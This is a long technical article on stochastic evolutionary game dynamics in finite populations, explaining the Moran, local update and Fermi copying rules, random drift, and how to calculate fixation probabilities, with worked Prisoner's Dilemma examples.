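# Stochastic dynamics of competing strategies in finite populations, with copying rates set by fitness differences

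## Games, fitness and chance in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how competing behaviours spread or die out in a population. One branch, stochastic evolutionary game dynamics, models a population of fixed size in which each individual uses one of a few strategies. Individuals interact and earn payoffs, and occasionally one copies another's strategy. They copy high earners more often than low earners, but chance plays a part in every event. Researchers use these models to work out which strategy comes to dominate, when a strategy dies out, and how long either takes. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) proposed the copying rule central to these models, the "local update" process, in which an individual compares its payoff with one other individual's.

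The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out game theory in a 1944 book, and most of the early work assumed that players think through what their opponents will do. In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the American scientist George Price applied it to animal contests, where the players don't reason and a strategy's payoff is its effect on reproduction. They had forerunners, as Sigmund (2005) recounts in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*. The biologist William Hamilton had used game theory to study sex ratios in 1967, and John Nash's 1949 thesis contained a passage, unpublished at the time, about populations of players who merely accumulate experience.

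### Payoffs and the three kinds of game

The simplest case has two strategies, A and B, and individuals who meet in pairs. Four numbers describe it:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| a user of A earns | a | b |
| a user of B earns | c | d |

Suppose that N individuals make up the population and that i of them use A. Everyone meets everyone else equally often, and nobody meets themselves. A user of A therefore has N − 1 possible partners, of whom i − 1 use A and N − i use B. A user of B has i partners who use A and N − i − 1 who use B. The average payoffs are

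π_A = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1)

π_B = [c·i + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper and collecting the terms that contain i gives

π_A − π_B = u·i + v, where u = (a − b − c + d) / (N − 1) and v = (bN − dN − a + d) / (N − 1).

Much of the later mathematics is tractable only because this payoff difference is linear in i. Linearity also means that the difference crosses zero at most once, so apart from ties there are few kinds of game.

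In a large population, the kind of game depends on whether a or c is larger, which determines who does better when nearly everyone uses A, and on whether b or d is larger, which determines who does better when nearly everyone uses B. If a > c and b > d, users of A get a higher payoff whatever the others do, and A dominates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a defector always does better than a cooperator in the same population, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. If a > c but d > b, the game is a coordination game, in which the common strategy does better, as with driving on the left or the right. If c > a and b > d, the rare strategy does better and the two can coexist. An example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which aggression is advantageous as long as few others are aggressive.

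Coordination and coexistence games have a mixed equilibrium, a share of A at which both strategies earn the same. Setting the two payoffs equal in a very large population puts it at

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

The table below gives one example of each type. The dominance game comes from *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review by Traulsen and Hauert (2009), and the other two come from *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* by Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004). The last two columns follow from the formula for the payoff difference.

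| Game | a, b, c, d | x* | Who earns more, N = 10 | Who earns more, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 2, 5, 1, 3 | none | A always | A always |
| Coordination | 2.9, 1.8, 2.2, 2 | 2/9 | A from 4 users upwards | A from 24 users upwards |
| Coexistence | 1.9, 1.1, 2, 1 | 1/2 | B always | A up to 45 users, B from 46 |

The coexistence row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. The game has a balance point at one half in a large population but none in a population of ten. Individuals do not play against themselves, so the two payoffs are equal when N·x* + (a − d)/(a − b − c + d) individuals use A. The second term does not grow with the population. For this game it is −4.5, which hardly matters among ten thousand individuals, but among ten it moves the balance point from 5 users of A to 0.5, fewer than one individual.

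Taylor and colleagues found games in which a small population reverses dominance. With payoffs a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, users of A earn more at every share in an infinite population, but users of B earn more at every composition when there are 21 individuals or fewer. When N = 2, for example, the user of A gets 1.02 and the user of B gets 3, and a and d do not matter because neither individual can meet another user of its own strategy. A strategy can be ahead in a tiny population simply because it leaves its opponent with little, which biologists call spite. Taylor and colleagues also proved that selection favours A at every population size when b > c as well as a > c and b > d, as in the dominance game in the table.

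### The replicator equation

The classical way to turn payoffs into change over time is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, wrote down for populations of any number of strategies. They started from exponential growth. If the users of A multiply at a rate equal to their payoff, and the users of B likewise, then the share of A grows at a rate equal to A's payoff minus the population average. For two strategies, with x the share of A, this becomes

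ẋ = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B),

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes and the payoffs are now π_A = ax + b(1 − x) and π_B = cx + d(1 − x). In words, a strategy's share grows when its users earn more than average and shrinks when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when both strategies are common and brings it to a halt when either is absent.

In the equation, the type of game and the starting shares determine the outcome. A dominant strategy takes over from any starting share above zero. In a coordination game, A takes over if it starts above x* and disappears if it starts below. In a coexistence game, the population settles at x* and stays there permanently.

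These dynamics are deterministic, so two populations with the same starting share have the same future. Because x is a proportion of an infinite population, the share of a declining strategy keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Chance can eliminate a strategy, or let one take over from the side of x* where selection works against it, only in a finite population.

### Random drift

Suppose ten individuals each use strategy A or B, and the choice has no effect on their payoffs. At each time step, one individual drawn at random produces a copy of itself, which replaces an individual drawn at random from the same ten. With five users of each strategy, the number of A users rises with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%, falls with probability 25%, and otherwise stays the same. With a single A user, the number rises with probability 1/10 × 9/10 = 9% and falls with probability 9%. The first time the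 number changes, A therefore goes extinct with probability 1/2.

Nothing pushes the population in either direction, and yet it cannot stay mixed for ever. Sooner or later a run of chance events takes the number of A users to zero or to ten, and from there it cannot move, since nobody is left to copy the missing strategy from. Change of this sort, caused by chance alone, is random drift. (Physicists use "drift" for nearly the opposite, the average push in one direction, a clash that Traulsen and Hauert note as a source of confusion.)

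Steps up and steps down are equally likely, so the number of A users, averaged over many repetitions, stays at its starting value of 1. Every repetition ends with either zero or ten A users, so one in ten must end with A everywhere to keep the average at 1. In general, a strategy with no payoff advantage that starts with i users in a population of N takes over with probability i/N, so a single newcomer does so with probability 1/N. This takeover is called fixation, and selection favours a newcomer only if its fixation probability is higher than 1/N.

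Drift weakens as the population grows. In a population of 10,000, a single replacement changes the share of A by 0.01 percentage points, and random increases and decreases mostly cancel before they produce a large change.

### Reproduction or imitation

The word "copy" has two meanings in this literature, and the same equations describe both. Individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well, or they may have offspring who use their parents' strategy. Taylor and Jonker gave both interpretations in 1978.

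In the genetic interpretation, a strategy is an inherited trait and its payoff is measured in offspring. Traulsen and Hauert give as examples competing strains of bacteria, cooperation among viruses, and the mating strategies of certain lizards. Each time step is a birth and a death. In the cultural interpretation, individuals live on and change their behaviour because they have seen someone else do better. They don't need to understand the game, only to notice who is successful and imitate them, which takes far less thought than classical game theory assumes. Each time step is an encounter between two people, and the same person may switch strategies many times.

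The arithmetic is the same whether the process represents reproduction or imitation, but the interpretation affects which assumptions are believable. It is easy to believe that fitter bacteria leave more descendants, but harder to believe that a person weighs the success of everyone in the population before deciding whom to imitate.

### The Moran process

The standard model on the genetic side is older than evolutionary game theory. The Australian statistician Patrick Moran devised it for genes in a population of constant size. Each time step of the Moran process has three parts:

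1. Draw one individual for reproduction, with probability proportional to its fitness.
2. Let it produce one identical offspring.
3. Let the offspring replace an individual drawn at random from the whole population.

In Moran's version fitness was a fixed property of the gene. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, made it depend on the game, and so on how many others use each strategy. They set the fitness of a user of A to

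f_A = 1 − w + w·π_A

and that of a user of B to f_B = 1 − w + w·π_B. The 1 is a baseline that everybody shares, and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. At w = 0 the game has no effect and only drift remains. At w = 1 fitness is the payoff and nothing else. Fitness cannot be negative, so a game with negative payoffs puts a ceiling on w. The number of A users rises by one with probability

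[i·f_A / (i·f_A + (N − i)·f_B)] × (N − i)/N,

which is the chance that a user of A reproduces times the chance that the offspring replaces a user of B. The probability of a fall by one has the same form with the roles exchanged.

In the dominance game of the table, a single user of A among nine users of B earns 5, while the B users earn 2.78 on average. With w = 0.1 the fitnesses are 1.4 and 1.18, and the number of A users rises with probability 10.5% and falls with probability 8.8%, compared with 9% each way under pure drift. Although the A user earns almost twice as much as the others, the first change in the number of A users still has about a 46% chance of eliminating A. Even at w = 1 that chance is 36%.

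In an early study of the model, Nowak and colleagues pitted tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, against unconditional defection in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a coordination game, so under the replicator equation a lone cooperator in a large population of defectors always dies out. They showed that in populations of intermediate size its fixation probability can exceed 1/N, which means that selection favours the replacement of the defectors. They also pointed out that w, which strongly affects the dynamics in finite populations, cancels out of the deterministic equation.

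*More can be better* (2022) dates the study of evolutionary games in finite populations from this adaptation of Moran's process. That gives the adaptation slightly too much credit, since Taylor and colleagues list several earlier simulations of the Hawk-Dove game under an equivalent rule. The people who ran them disagreed about the results. David Fogel and co-workers stressed how far finite populations could depart from the replicator equation, while Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack thought the two agreed fairly well.

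### The question open in 2005

By 2005 there were two descriptions of the same dynamics, a smooth equation for infinite populations and a random process for finite ones, but no settled account of how one turned into the other. The equation also came in two versions, which added to the difficulty. The standard replicator equation is given above. The adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith discussed in his 1982 book, has the same right-hand side divided by the average fitness of the population.

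When two strategies compete in one population, dividing by average fitness changes the speed of evolution but not its direction or end point, because average fitness is positive. With two interacting populations, whether to divide matters much more, as Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes" game shows. Males are either faithful or philanderers, and females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. When females are coy, faithful males do better. Once most males are faithful, fast females do better because they skip the long courtship. Philanderers then prosper, which makes it pay to be coy again. With Dawkins's payoffs, the populations are in balance when five eighths of the males are faithful and five sixths of the females are coy.

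In Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986), *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, the population circles the balance point forever under the standard equation but spirals in and comes to rest there under the adjusted one. Males and females have different average payoffs, so dividing by average payoff changes the rates at which the two sexes evolve by different factors, which changes the population's path.

Maynard Smith had asked which of the two equations was the right one for evolution. Nobody could tell from the equations alone, because both are consistent with the idea that successful strategies spread. Traulsen and colleagues instead modelled single individuals, specifying who copies whom and with what probability, and then increased the population size to see which equation resulted.

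## How strategies are copied at rates set by payoff differences

In the local update process, one time step is an encounter between two individuals:

1. Draw an individual at random from the population. Only this individual can change its strategy.
2. Draw a second individual at random to serve as its model.
3. Let the first individual copy the model's strategy with probability

p = 1/2 + (w/2) × (π_model − π_own) / Δ_max.

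The selection intensity w lies between 0 and 1, and Δ_max is the largest payoff difference possible in the game. Dividing the payoff difference by Δ_max keeps the copying probability p between 0 and 1. When the two payoffs are equal or w = 0, p is 1/2. At w = 1, an individual at the greatest possible disadvantage always copies, and one at the greatest possible advantage never does.

In the 2009 review by Traulsen and Hauert, the rule appears with the two payoffs swapped and a factor of 1/2 missing. This is clearly a misprint, because that version makes individuals prefer the worse strategy and allows probabilities above 1. The 2005 paper has the correct form.

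### The chance of gaining or losing one user

The number of A users, i, changes only when the two individuals drawn have different strategies. For A to gain a user, the first individual must use B, which has probability (N − i)/N, the second must use A, which has probability i/N, and the first must then copy the second. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

T+ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × [1/2 + (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ_max].

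For A to lose a user, the two must come up in the opposite order, and the payoff difference changes sign:

T− = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × [1/2 − (w/2)(π_A − π_B)/Δ_max].

With the remaining probability, 1 − T+ − T−, nothing changes. These formulas allow the same individual to be drawn twice, in which case nothing happens. Ruling that out multiplies T+ and T− by N/(N − 1), which only makes the process slightly faster.

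In their 2005 paper, Traulsen and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses 0.5 and its partner gains 1. They added 0.5 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers. A defector then earns 0.5 against another defector and 1.5 against a cooperator, while a cooperator earns 0 against a defector and 1 against another cooperator. The largest possible payoff difference is 1.5.

Let A be defection, and put one defector among nine cooperators with w = 0.1. The defector meets only cooperators and earns 1.5. Each cooperator meets eight cooperators and the defector, and earns 8/9, or 0.889. The difference is 0.611, about 41% of the largest possible. A cooperator whose model is the defector therefore copies it with probability 52.04%, and the defector copies a cooperator with probability 47.96%. Each kind of encounter comes up in 9% of time steps, so

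T+ = 9% × 0.5204 = 4.68% and T− = 9% × 0.4796 = 4.32%.

In the other 91% of time steps, the population does not change. The defector earns 69% more than anyone else, but the first change in the number of defectors has a 48% chance of eliminating it.

### What is proportional to the payoff difference

Individuals in this process often copy strategies that do worse than their own. The payoff difference only tips the balance between two large flows in opposite directions. Subtracting T− from T+ cancels the coin tosses and leaves the net flow:

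T+ − T− = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × w(π_A − π_B)/Δ_max.

In the example, the net flow is 0.37 percentage points per time step. If the payoff difference doubled, the net flow would double to 0.73 points, but T+ would rise only from 4.68% to 4.87%. In *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018) describe an individual as adopting its model's strategy at a rate proportional to the payoff difference. This common shorthand is correct for the net flow but not for either one-way rate.

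Under the local update process, T+ and T− add up to (i/N) × ((N − i)/N), which does not depend on payoffs. Payoffs therefore affect the direction of change but not how often it happens.

With x = i/N, the net flow is x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) times the constant w/Δ_max. This is the right-hand side of the standard replicator equation, with the constant slowing the dynamics. In a very large population, the defectors of the example have a payoff advantage of 0.5, so while they are rare their share grows by about 3% per generation (N time steps). The Moran process has the same form of net flow divided by the average fitness, which leads to the adjusted replicator equation. Maynard Smith had asked which equation is right, and these results show that it depends on how individuals copy or replace one another.

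Without selection, the local update process also runs more slowly than the Moran process. With one A user in ten, the number of A users rises or falls by one with probability 4.5% each, half the Moran figure, because half of the encounters end without copying. Letting the second individual copy the first whenever the first does not copy the second removes this difference. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) note in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* that the process then runs twice as fast and its random fluctuations grow by a factor of √2.

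### Copying only those who do better

Economists had already studied a rule under which no one copies a less successful individual. Schlag (1998), in *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, considered individuals with limited memory who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs, like gamblers facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Between choices, each one sees the action and payoff of one other individual. Schlag found that, among rules that raise the expected payoff whatever the odds, the best is to copy only an individual who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. A follow-up paper, *Which one should I imitate?*, calls this the proportional imitation rule.

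The physicist Dirk Helbing arrived at similar rates earlier in the 1990s, in work on social behaviour that treated encounters between people like collisions between particles. Claussen (2008) remarks in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* that evolutionary game theorists did not take up Helbing's framework at the time.

In the notation used here, the rule is

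p = w(π_model − π_own)/Δ_max if the model earns more, and p = 0 otherwise.

Suppose that users of A always earn more than users of B, by a constant difference δ. Then T− = 0, since no user of A ever copies a user of B, and

T+ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × wδ/Δ_max.

The net flow is exactly that of the local update process, so an infinite population would behave identically under either rule. A finite population behaves very differently, because under this rule the number of A users can never fall. A single A mutant is therefore certain to take over, however weak selection is.

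The time this takes is also easy to calculate. With i users of A, the mean wait for the next one is 1/T+ time steps. Adding up the waits from i = 1 to i = N − 1 gives

Σ N²/(i(N − i)) × Δ_max/(wδ).

Each term N²/(i(N − i)) equals N × [1/i + 1/(N − i)]. As i runs from 1 to N − 1, the first fraction and the second each add up to the harmonic number H(N − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1). The mean time to takeover is therefore

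2N·H(N − 1) × Δ_max/(wδ) time steps.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with N = 10 and w = 0.1, H(9) is 2.83 and the mean time is about 1,390 time steps, or 139 generations. The defector always wins, whereas under the local update process, with the same payoffs and net flow, it wins only about 14% of the time.

In coordination and coexistence games too, the starting numbers alone determine the outcome, as they do under the replicator equation. With the coexistence payoffs in the earlier table and N = 100, the number of A users reaches 45 or 46, on either side of the balance point, and then alternates between the two forever. The copying of worse strategies therefore causes most of the distinctive behaviour of finite populations in these models, including takeovers by a strategy that earns less.

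### The Fermi process

The linear rule needs Δ_max, and it has a maximum strength, w = 1. A popular alternative has neither feature. In the Fermi process, an encounter goes as before, but the copying probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_model − π_own))).

As the payoff difference grows from very negative to very positive, p rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, passing through 1/2 when the payoffs are equal. The selection intensity β can be zero or any positive number. The formula comes from statistical physics, where it gives the probability that a particle occupies a state of a given energy, with β as the inverse of temperature. Some authors therefore speak of a "temperature of selection". Copying is almost random when this temperature is high and depends strongly on payoffs when it is low.

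Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, introduced the process into the theory of finite populations under the name "pairwise comparison". They credit the formula to earlier work by the economist Lawrence Blume in 1993 and the physicists György Szabó and Csaba Tőke in 1998. The probabilities of gaining and losing a user are

T+ = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) / (1 + e^(−β(π_A − π_B)))

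T− = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) / (1 + e^(+β(π_A − π_B))).

Dividing the second by the first gives T−/T+ = e^(−β(π_A − π_B)). Calculating which strategy takes over requires products of these ratios, which reduce to sums of payoff differences in the exponent. This makes the Fermi process much easier to solve than the linear rule.

When selection is weak the two rules agree. For a small number z, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is approximately 1/2 + z/4, so the Fermi probability becomes

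p ≈ 1/2 + (β/4)(π_model − π_own).

The linear rule has w/(2Δ_max) in place of β/4, so the two match if

β = 2w/Δ_max.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.1, this gives β = 0.133. A cooperator then copies a defector with probability 52.036% under the Fermi rule and 52.037% under the linear one. At w = 1 and β = 1.33, the probabilities are still close, at 69.3% and 70.4%. The rules give clearly different probabilities when payoff differences are near the largest possible, as the table below shows for all three copying rules at w = 1 and β = 2/Δ_max.

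| Model's payoff minus own, as a share of Δ_max | Local update | Fermi | Copy only the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| −1/2 | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| +1/2 | 75% | 73% | 50% |
| +1 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

At very large β the Fermi process becomes a rule that Traulsen and Hauert call "imitate the better". Individuals always copy a model that earns more, however small the difference, and never one that earns less. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, describe this limit as only half deterministic. The direction of change is certain, but its duration is random, because the population changes only when two individuals with different strategies happen to meet. A dominant mutant in a population of N = 10 takes over in 2N·H(N − 1), or about 57, time steps on average. Altrock and Traulsen designed a process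 that also removes this randomness, in which individuals with high payoffs are more likely to reproduce and those with low payoffs are more likely to die. Under very strong selection, one user of the better strategy replaces one user of the worse strategy at every time step, so the same mutant takes over in exactly nine steps.

Values of β from different papers may not be directly comparable. The 2006 paper adds up each individual's payoffs from all its encounters, while the formulas here use the average. Totals are N − 1 times as large as averages, so its β of 0.05 in a population of 20 corresponds to 0.95 in the notation used here, and selection that looks weak in such a paper may be fairly strong.

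The linear and Fermi formulas are special only in being convenient. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* treats the general case, in which the copying probability is some function of the selection intensity and the payoff difference. Because any such rule depends only on payoff differences, the two numbers u and v completely describe a two-strategy game, whereas the Moran process needs all four payoffs.

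### Payoffs from a handful of games

So far each individual's payoff has been its average over encounters with everybody else. Real individuals have usually had only a few encounters, so their payoffs depend partly on luck. Under the linear rule, this does not change the average copying probability. Since p is a straight-line function of the payoff difference, its average over all possible samples equals p at the average payoff difference. This does not hold for the Fermi rule, because its curve is S-shaped.

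In a population of five defectors and five cooperators playing the same Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that a defector and a cooperator each play one game against a randomly drawn member of the population before their payoffs are compared. The defector earns 0.5 with probability 4/9 and 1.5 with probability 5/9. The cooperator earns 0 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. Out of 81 equally likely cases, the defector is ahead by 1.5 in 25, ahead by 0.5 in 40, and behind by 0.5 in 16. Its average lead is 0.611, as before, so at w = 0.1 the linear rule still makes a cooperator copy a defector with probability 52.04%.

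Under the Fermi rule with β = 4, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 92% if they compare expected payoffs. If each has played only one game, the probability is 88% when the defector is ahead by 0.5, almost 100% when it is ahead by 1.5, and 12% when it is behind. The average is 77%, which is what β = 1.9 would give with expected payoffs, so chance in the payoffs roughly halves the effective selection intensity. The average falls because bad luck for the defector lowers the copying probability a lot, while good luck can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 100%.

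*Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2007) studies this effect in populations whose members have random numbers of interactions. Two users of the same strategy can then have different payoffs, which reduces the intensity of selection. The paper derives a simple approximation for the average effect, and corrections to it. When β is small, the Fermi curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so sampling has little effect.

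Sampling also means that individuals can copy the worse strategy under the copy-only-the-better rule. In 16 of the 81 cases, the defector earns less than the cooperator and copies it. At w = 0.1, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 4.7%, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.7%. The difference is the same as with expected payoffs, so the net flow does not change, but a better strategy can now go extinct. This matters for Schlag's version of the rule, in which individuals see only realized outcomes.

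Under the linear rule, the number of games each individual plays matters only if the two individuals being compared always play each other as well. Hauert and Miȩkisz showed that the average payoff difference then depends on the number of partners, k, because a cooperator gives the benefit directly to its rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector's lead becomes the cost plus the benefit divided by k, which is 0.75 with four partners and 1.5 with one. The same formula gives the 0.611 in the first example, where ten individuals all play one another. Each has nine partners, including its rival, so the lead is 0.5 + 1/9 = 0.611.

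In coexistence games, whether rivals play each other can have a large effect. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, both get home if anyone shovels, and each would rather the other did it. When each individual has four partners, a cost at which 70% shovel if rivals do not play each other leads only 50% to shovel if they do. At costs where 40% or fewer would shovel if rivals did not play each other, nobody shovels if they do. Simulations by Hauert and Miȩkisz with 10,000 individuals agreed with these formulas, and they argue that the effect changes the interpretation of a whole literature on populations simulated on a grid, where rivals are neighbours and do play each other. Those simulations had appeared to show that spatial structure sometimes hinders cooperation in this game. Compared with a well-mixed population in which rivals also play each other,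 spatial structure always helped cooperation.

### What an individual has to know

The Moran process draws a parent with probability proportional to fitness, which requires knowing the fitness of every member of the population. In 2005 Traulsen and colleagues considered this a very strong requirement and presented their rule as based entirely on local information. An individual needs to know only its own payoff, that of one other individual, and the constant Δ_max.

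Claussen pointed out a weakness in this argument. Although the comparison is local, it uses payoffs averaged over encounters with the whole population. The usual defence is that individuals play many games between copying events. The linear rule has a better defence, because it works equally well with sampled payoffs. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2017) shows this with a process that needs only three individuals per event. Two of them each play one game against the third, and one then replaces the other's type with a probability that depends linearly on the two payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector's payoff is exactly 0.5 higher than a cooperator's in every such comparison, whoever the third individual is. The Fermi rule has no equivalent defence except at weak selection.

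The processes also differ in structure, since reproduction and replacement are a single event in pairwise comparison but two independent events in a Moran-type process (Wu and colleagues, 2015). In the Moran process, T+ and T− are therefore both divided by the average fitness, and the total amount of change depends on the payoffs. Adding a constant to every payoff also weakens selection in the Moran process, but it has no effect on a rule that uses only payoff differences. The 0.5 added to the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs was needed for the Moran process, because the 2005 simulations used w = 0.9 and a cooperator among defectors would otherwise have had a negative fitness, 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35.

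These differences matter less under weak selection. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, expanded the Moran and Fermi probabilities for small selection intensities. The ratio T−/T+ is approximately 1 − w(π_A − π_B) for the Moran process and 1 − β(π_A − π_B) for the Fermi process. The two have the same takeover probabilities if w = β, although they run at different speeds. For the local update process the ratio is 1 − 2w(π_A − π_B)/Δ_max, so at the same small w it favours the better strategy less strongly than the Moran process if Δ_max is above 2, and more strongly if it is below 2, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

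All of these pairwise rules assume that another individual's success is a useful guide to one's own. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) does not use them for players who face different sets of partners, because a strategy that gives one player a high payoff may give another a low one. It instead uses "introspection dynamics", in which a player compares its current strategy with another it could use.

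### More than two strategies

The local update rule extends to any number of strategies without modification, because an encounter always involves only two individuals. Let x_k be the share of strategy k and π_k its payoff. The 2006 generalisation by Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert gives the probability that a user of strategy k becomes a user of strategy j in one time step as

T_kj = x_k·x_j × [1/2 + (w/2)(π_j − π_k)/Δ_max].

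To find the net flow into strategy k, subtract all the flows out of it from all the flows into it. Each rival j contributes x_k·x_j × w(π_k − π_j)/Δ_max, and because the shares add up to 1, the sum over all rivals is

(w/Δ_max) × x_k × (π_k − π̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy in the middle of the range gains users from those that earn less and loses users to those that earn more, and the balance of the two is again the standard replicator equation, now for any number of strategies.

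In the local update process, the size of the random fluctuations depends only on the strategies' shares and on N, not on the payoffs. As with two strategies, the reason is that the flows in opposite directions between strategies k and j always add up to x_k·x_j. This independence from payoffs makes the process unusually simple to analyse when there are many strategies. In the Moran process and under the copy-only-the-better rule, the payoffs affect the fluctuations too.

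## Exact calculations of which strategy takes over

With two strategies and no mutation, every run of these processes ends with one strategy extinct. The probabilities T+ and T− are enough to calculate the exact chance of each outcome. Traulsen and Hauert give the standard derivation, which is only a few lines long.

Let φ_i be the probability that A takes over when it has i users. One time step later A has i + 1 users with probability T+, i − 1 with probability T−, and otherwise still i. The chance of takeover now must equal the average of the chances from those three positions:

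φ_i = T−·φ_{i−1} + (1 − T+ − T−)·φ_i + T+·φ_{i+1}.

Here T+ and T− take their values at i users. Rearranging gives

φ_{i+1} − φ_i = r_i × (φ_i − φ_{i−1}), where r_i = T−/T+.

In words, each extra user of A raises A's chance by r_i times as much as the previous one did. The first user raises it from 0 to φ_1, the second adds r_1·φ_1, the third adds r_1·r_2·φ_1, and so on. Since φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, the N increments add up to 1, and therefore

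φ_1 = 1 / (1 + r_1 + r_1·r_2 + … + r_1·r_2⋯r_{N−1}).

To start from i users instead of one, multiply φ_1 by the first i terms of the sum in the denominator. The last increment, φ_N − φ_{N−1}, is the chance that A fails when only one individual still uses B, which is the fixation probability of a lone B newcomer. Writing ρ_A and ρ_B for the fixation probabilities of lone newcomers,

ρ_B = ρ_A × r_1·r_2⋯r_{N−1}.

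These formulas depend only on the ratio T−/T+. Time steps in which nothing changes delay the outcome but don't affect which strategy takes over, so it doesn't matter here that the local update process runs at half the speed of the Moran process.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, with A as defection and a population of three, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, whether there are one or two defectors. With w = 0.1 and a largest payoff difference of 1.5, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 8/15 and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 7/15, so r is 7/8. The sum in the denominator is 1 + 7/8 + 49/64 = 169/64. A lone defector therefore takes over with probability 64/169, or 37.9%, and a lone cooperator with probability 49/169, or 29.0%. Without selection, each would take over with probability 1/3.

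The defectors' lead is also the same at every composition in larger populations, so r is constant and the sum is a geometric series:

φ_i = (1 − r^i) / (1 − r^N).

| Population | r | Lone defector wins | Lone cooperator wins | Without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 37.9% | 29.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.922 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.934 | 6.6% | 0.008% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.935 | 6.5% | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ % | 0.1% |

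In a population of ten, a lone cooperator is only about half as likely to take over as a lone defector. In a population of a hundred, the cooperator takes over about once in 12,800 attempts, and a lone defector is 840 times as likely to do so. Yet selection in each encounter is slightly weaker in the larger population, because the defectors' lead falls from 0.611 to 0.510.

Taking over a larger population requires more steps. A lone defector's main danger is extinction in the first few copying events, and that danger is nearly the same in a population of any size. In the population of 100, ten defectors already have a 49% chance of taking over and thirty have an 87% chance, so the remaining conversions hardly matter. The defector's chance therefore levels off at about 6.5%. A cooperator has to make 99 net gains against a small but steady disadvantage. Each additional member of the population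 multiplies its chance by roughly 0.935, which halves it about every ten individuals.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found the same pattern for the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. As the population grows, a dominant newcomer's fixation probability approaches 1 − d/b, which is 40% for the dominance game in the first section's table, while a dominated newcomer's shrinks exponentially. In a coordination game, the fixation probability shrinks exponentially for both strategies because each is at a disadvantage when rare.

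Under the Fermi process r equals e^(−βδ) when the payoff difference has a constant value δ, and the formula becomes

φ_i = (1 − e^(−βδi)) / (1 − e^(−βδN)).

The expression is the same as for a gene whose carriers have a fixed relative fitness of e^(βδ), so a game of this type has the same takeover probabilities as ordinary selection without a game. With β = 0.133, which matches w = 0.1, a lone defector among ten has a 14.04% chance of taking over, the same to two decimals as under the local update process. Traulsen and colleagues checked the formula in 2006 by simulating a similar Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of 20, with 10,000 runs for each starting number of cooperators, and the share of runs that cooperators won matched it. At the weakest selection they tried, the formula gives cooperators an 11% chance of taking over when they start as half the population.

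The Fermi process also has an exact expression when the payoff difference varies with i. Adding up the differences u·i + v in the exponent gives

φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−β[u·k(k+1)/2 + v·k])), with k running from 1 to N − 1.

The linear rule leaves a product of fractions that a computer can evaluate easily but that shows little about how the payoffs affect the result. To study this effect, most authors assume weak selection.

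### The weak-selection formula

Write δ_i for the payoff difference at i users of A. The weak-selection ratios of the previous section are then r_i ≈ 1 − s·δ_i, where s is w for the Moran process, β for the Fermi process and 2w/Δ_max for the local update process. The product of the first k ratios is approximately 1 − s(δ_1 + … + δ_k). Adding up these products for all k from 1 to N − 1 counts δ_1 in every one of them, δ_2 in all but one, and δ_{N−1} only once. The fixation probability is therefore

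ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (s/N²) × [(N − 1)δ_1 + (N − 2)δ_2 + … + 1·δ_{N−1}].

Putting in the payoffs gives

ρ_A ≈ (1/N) × [1 + (s/6)(P·N − Q)], where P = a + 2b − c − 2d and Q = 2a + b + c − 4d.

The local update and Moran processes thus have the same formula, except that P and Q have an additional factor of 2/Δ_max under local update (Traulsen and colleagues, 2005). This factor is 4/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

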